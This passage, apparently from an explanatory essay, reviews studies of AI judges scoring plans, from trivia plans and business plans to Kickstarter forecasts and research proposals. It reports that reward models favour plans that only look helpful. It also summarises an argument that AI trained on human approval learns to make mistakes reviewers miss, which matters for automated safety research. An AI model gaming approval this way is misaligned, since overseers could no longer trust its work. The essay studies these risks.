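| Success of a GPT-4o agent that used the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

None of the signals reached 63 per cent, where chance would give 50. But even a perfect predictor would have fallen well short of 100, because only about seven people used each plan. If 80 per cent of people succeed with one plan and 70 per cent with another, and seven people try each, the better plan will have more successes only about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. Recording how long people took makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than success counts alone.

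Another test in the study is less affected by this noise. Since the researchers assigned plans at random, they could compare people who received the plan they preferred with people who received the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and equally fast. People couldn't reliably pick the plan that would help them personally, so the problem was not just that different people need different plans.

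The reward models tended to favour the plans people liked. In trivia, they matched users' preferences 62.8 per cent of the time on average but picked the more helpful plan only 51.9 per cent of the time. In mathematics, the averages were much closer, at 58.0 and 56.0 per cent, and two of the six models picked the more helpful plan more often than the preferred one. The trivia results therefore more strongly support Balepur and colleagues' warning that training on such scores may produce plans that only look helpful.

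Surface features explain part of the gap. Five of them, including the number of steps and the overlap with the question's wording, accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences in mathematics and 58 per cent in trivia. They accounted for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in what helped people.

Some faults appeared only when people used the plans. One trivia question was about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, and users preferred the plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit". Five people searched for that phrase and landed on a page about *John Carter*, which was a flop. The researchers examined 100 failures with unhelpful plans, and most happened because someone carried out a correct step badly. The vaccination plan could fail the same way if it sensibly tells clinic staff to record every parent's phone number but they are too busy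 to do it. A doctor who has worked in those clinics might predict that by drawing on her knowledge of them as well as the text of the plan.

### Business plans without a measure of success

*Need a Business Plan?*, a news story from Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school, quotes management researcher Harsh Ketkar as saying that AI was accurate in picking winners and "better at predicting which plan was ultimately going to be successful."

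*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared investors' scores with those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 138 business plans that start-ups had entered in a business school's competition. Three to five venture capitalists and other investors had already scored each plan. The model used the same ten criteria and wrote down each plan's strengths and weaknesses before scoring it. The researchers averaged its scores over three runs, and the correlation between these averages and the investors' average scores was 0.52.

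GPT-3.5 agreed with the investors' average more closely than individual investors agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, was 0.51 for the model and 0.25 between investors. This gap is partly because an average is easier to match than one person's score. If two investors' scores correlate at 0.25, one investor's scores should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, and the averages of two panels of four should correlate at about 0.57. By this rough calculation, GPT-3.5 matched the average better than another investor would have, but not quite as well as a second panel of four.

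However, the evaluation compares the model's scores only with the investors' scores and doesn't report how the companies later did, so it doesn't support the claim about eventual success. In a separate experiment, 250 people with investment experience gave higher scores to plans that a start-up accelerator had accepted than to those it had rejected. The accelerator's decisions are the closest thing to an outcome in this evidence, but they were also judgments about the plans, made before anyone knew which companies would succeed.

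A correlation of 0.52 with investors' scores is also weak evidence about the model's accuracy. If the investors' scores correlated at 0.45 with later success, the model's scores could correlate with success at anything from −0.53 to nearly 1. Felipe Csaszar, one of the study's three authors, has since made a similar point with different co-authors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, their draft paper, says that agreement between a model and investors could come from shared biases (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026).

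### Forecasting which ventures would raise money

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde tested forecasts against results for 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money for proposed products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every forecast before the results were known. Forecasters saw a 500-word summary of each project, written by GPT-5, that left out the product's name and the amount raised so far.

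Each AI model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. 346 managers each made three of these comparisons. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper during a recorded video call. The last column below shows how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five that raised the most brought in.

| Forecaster | Spearman correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
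|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The paper's introduction gives the best human's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60 per cent, but its results give 67 per cent, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and comparing the best of about 20 models with the best of three people favours the models. The average model is a fairer comparison. Its correlation works out to about 0.51 across 19 models from the paper's figures, slightly above the best investor's, so the models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on choosing the best model after seeing the results.

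The three investors were still a weak test of human expertise. They were MBA students or recent graduates, and they had to rank all 30 projects at once, while the models' rankings were built from hundreds of choices between two projects. The researchers say that building a ranking from pairs gives more stable results. In a second set of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, the correlations were somewhat lower, but many of the same models did well.

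The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, yet their top five picks raised far more money than the best investor's, so a foundation should choose its measure carefully. If it funds only a few plans, it needs a judge who can find the best ones, even if that judge misorders the mediocre ones. But the managers' result depends heavily on one project and could easily be different in another sample. That project raised $481,926, about 40 per cent of the total for the five projects that raised the most, so a forecaster who left it out could capture little more than 60 per cent of that total.

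Combining the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's ranking lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67.

Money pledged is a real outcome, but it measures how much the public liked a proposal, not whether the company delivered the product. Language models may be especially good at predicting what people will like because they learn from a huge amount of public writing. The vaccination trial depends more on ethics committees and clinic staff, so the Kickstarter results are weaker evidence about it.

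### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by other experts and the rest by a language model. The study compared review scores for the same ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes in score.

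| Measure | AI-written ideas | Human-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI-written ideas scored higher than the human-written ones on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, before anyone carried them out. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference is not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI-written ideas lost their lead than that the human-written ones were better.

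The first scores were based partly on guesses about results that reviewers of the finished work could see. Reviewers may also hold finished work to a higher standard of rigour, but that should have lowered the scores for both kinds of idea. The experts seem to have overrated the AI-written ideas in particular, and an AI judge trained to match their first scores would learn to do the same.

AI judges might make this mistake to a greater degree. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, AI judges scored AI-written plans almost a point higher than the physicists did. If such plans also tend to disappoint in practice, the physicists' lower scores were more accurate. This is a guess from two studies in different fields. No AI judge scored the ideas in the execution study, and nobody carried out the physics plans. The final scores in the execution study are also expert opinions, although better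 informed than the first ones.

### Predicting research results

Benchmark scores measure outcomes without depending on reviewers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), forecasters saw two research ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from conference papers. The researchers trained a language model on 6,000 pairs and used another 1,585 for testing, all of them published after the base model's training data ended.

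Their system combined a paper search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on known results. It was right on 77 per cent of all the test pairs. In language processing research, where it was compared with human experts, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. The researchers recruited 25 experts in total, many more than the three Kickstarter investors.

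But ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The system's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its training on past results. Models newer than o3, which dates from 2025, may do better without such training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, with training examples from public benchmark leaderboards.

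Ordinary models did well at predicting Kickstarter outcomes, probably because predicting which product the public will like is very different from predicting which technical method will score higher. A foundation shouldn't treat success at one task as evidence of success at the other. It probably couldn't copy the training method either, because it would need the results of hundreds or thousands of comparable plans.

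### How SoundnessBench decides which proposals are sound

Some of the evidence that AI judges are too optimistic about research plans treats expert opinion as the correct answer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell if the experiments in 1,099 machine-learning proposals would properly test their hypotheses. With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0 per cent of the proposals that experts had judged unsound.

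Ho and colleagues used a language model to extract proposals, without the results, from papers submitted to the conference ICLR. They labelled a proposal sound if reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and unsound if the average was 2 or less. They left out papers with scores in between and papers on which the reviewers differed widely. The AI judges saw only the proposal, but the reviewers had also read the results, and a disappointing result may have made the method look worse to them.

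To check whether hindsight explained the models' optimism, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same kind of text that the models received. The models approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound, so hindsight is unlikely to explain most of the optimism. But each label is also only one researcher's opinion, and the benchmark can't show whether the models or the researchers would better predict a project's results.

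A stricter prompt cut the models' approval rate for unsound proposals from 74.0 to 19.9 per cent, but it also cut their approval rate for sound ones from 91.8 to 36.2 per cent. The average of the rates at which they rejected unsound proposals and approved sound ones hardly changed, going from 58.9 to 58.2 per cent. So the prompt made the models stricter but, on average, no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

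Expert opinion may be a better standard than the outcome for judging whether a plan is sound. If the charity sends reminders to every clinic and vaccination rates rise, the trial still can't show that the reminders caused the rise, because it had no clinics for comparison. An expert can identify that fault from the plan alone. Ho and colleagues also inserted known flaws into proposals, so the right answer didn't depend on a reviewer's taste. They report that their checks as a whole point to a real weakness in the models' judgment.

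### When experts share the same mistake

Experts may also be wrong in the same direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about research on keeping advanced AI safe. Its concern is a future in which AI systems do much of this research and humans review it.

They begin with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, which is close to what judges of research proposals do. As historical evidence, they cite nineteenth-century physicists' wide acceptance of the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists corrected this mistake because later experiments could test the idea. Researchers correct mistakes less well in fields where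 claims are hard to verify, such as psychology.

If developers train an AI system on human approval, it learns to produce work that reviewers accept. Its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that for such tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness", and that in AI safety a mistake might be discovered only after it had caused serious harm.

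This matters for any AI judge whose target is agreement with experts. Averaging more experts' scores removes their individual errors but not the ones they share. If every expert's score is off by the same amount b, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of s, the average squared error of a panel of n experts is

b² + s²/n

Suppose all the doctors overrate the vaccination plan by one point because they assume that parents read text messages, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of one point. The average squared error would be 2 for a single doctor and 1.04 for the mean score of a panel of 25. If AI judges were evaluated against the panel's score, one that matched it exactly would appear perfect despite overrating the plan by about a point, while one that correctly accounted for parents ignoring the messages would appear inaccurate.

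However, Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often experts misjudge research plans, and they chose the aether example because the experts were wrong. They also don't claim that current AI systems judge better. They expect AI systems to inherit human errors, add unfamiliar ones and repeat the same mistakes across copies. One of their proposed tests for AI systems treats experts' answers as correct on tasks that are easy for experts but hard for non-experts.

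Bowkis and colleagues also propose using research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ended, much as *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* did. Their argument gives a foundation reason to trust agreement with experts more when those experts have seen the results of many similar plans, and less when they have had little feedback. The researchers in TASTE judged proposals in the field that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The models' low scores there show that they disagreed with those researchers, but don't show that they are worse at predicting which projects will succeed.

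### Luck, missing results and the choice of outcome

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard, because a good plan can fail through bad luck. Suppose one plan has a 70 per cent chance of success, another has a 50 per cent chance, and their outcomes are independent. Only the better plan will succeed in 35 per cent of cases, and only the worse plan in 15 per cent. A judge who knew the exact chances would favour the better plan and still be wrong in three out of ten cases where only one plan succeeded.

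Comparing the accuracy of two judges requires many results. In the earlier example, the doctor and the AI judge disagree on 40 per cent of pairs, and the AI judge is right in 60 per cent of those disagreements. A study would need about 200 disagreements to have a good chance of detecting this difference. That would take about 500 pairs of comparable plans, and few foundations fund that many.

A foundation also sees results only for the plans it funds. Suppose the doctor chooses 20 plans out of 100, and 12 succeed. The AI judge would have chosen 10 of the same plans, 7 of which succeed, and 10 others that nobody carries out. Its 20 plans might have produced anywhere from 7 to 17 successes, so the foundation can't tell whether the AI judge would have done better or worse than the doctor. Funding a few plans by lottery would supply some of the missing results. Balepur and colleagues avoided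 the problem by assigning plans at random, and the Kickstarter projects went ahead regardless of the forecasts.

Funding can also help make a favourable judgment come true. A start-up that wins a competition gets money and attention, which may be why it later does well.

Many results arrive too late to be useful. By the time the two-year vaccination trial ends, the foundation will probably have replaced the model that scored it. Testing a new model on old plans is quicker, but its training data may include the results. Researchers therefore tend to study recent plans with quick results, such as a few weeks of fundraising or three minutes of trivia. Such plans are the least like those with many dependent steps.

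Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Suppose the vaccination trial finishes on time and shows clearly that the reminders make no difference. The charity may consider it a failure because no more children were vaccinated, while a public health researcher may consider it a success because other charities can save their money. If the doctor and the AI judge had both predicted this result but scored the plan differently because they valued it differently, the result would not show that either was wrong. The foundation would have to decide what it wanted from the trial, as with defensible differences in weight.
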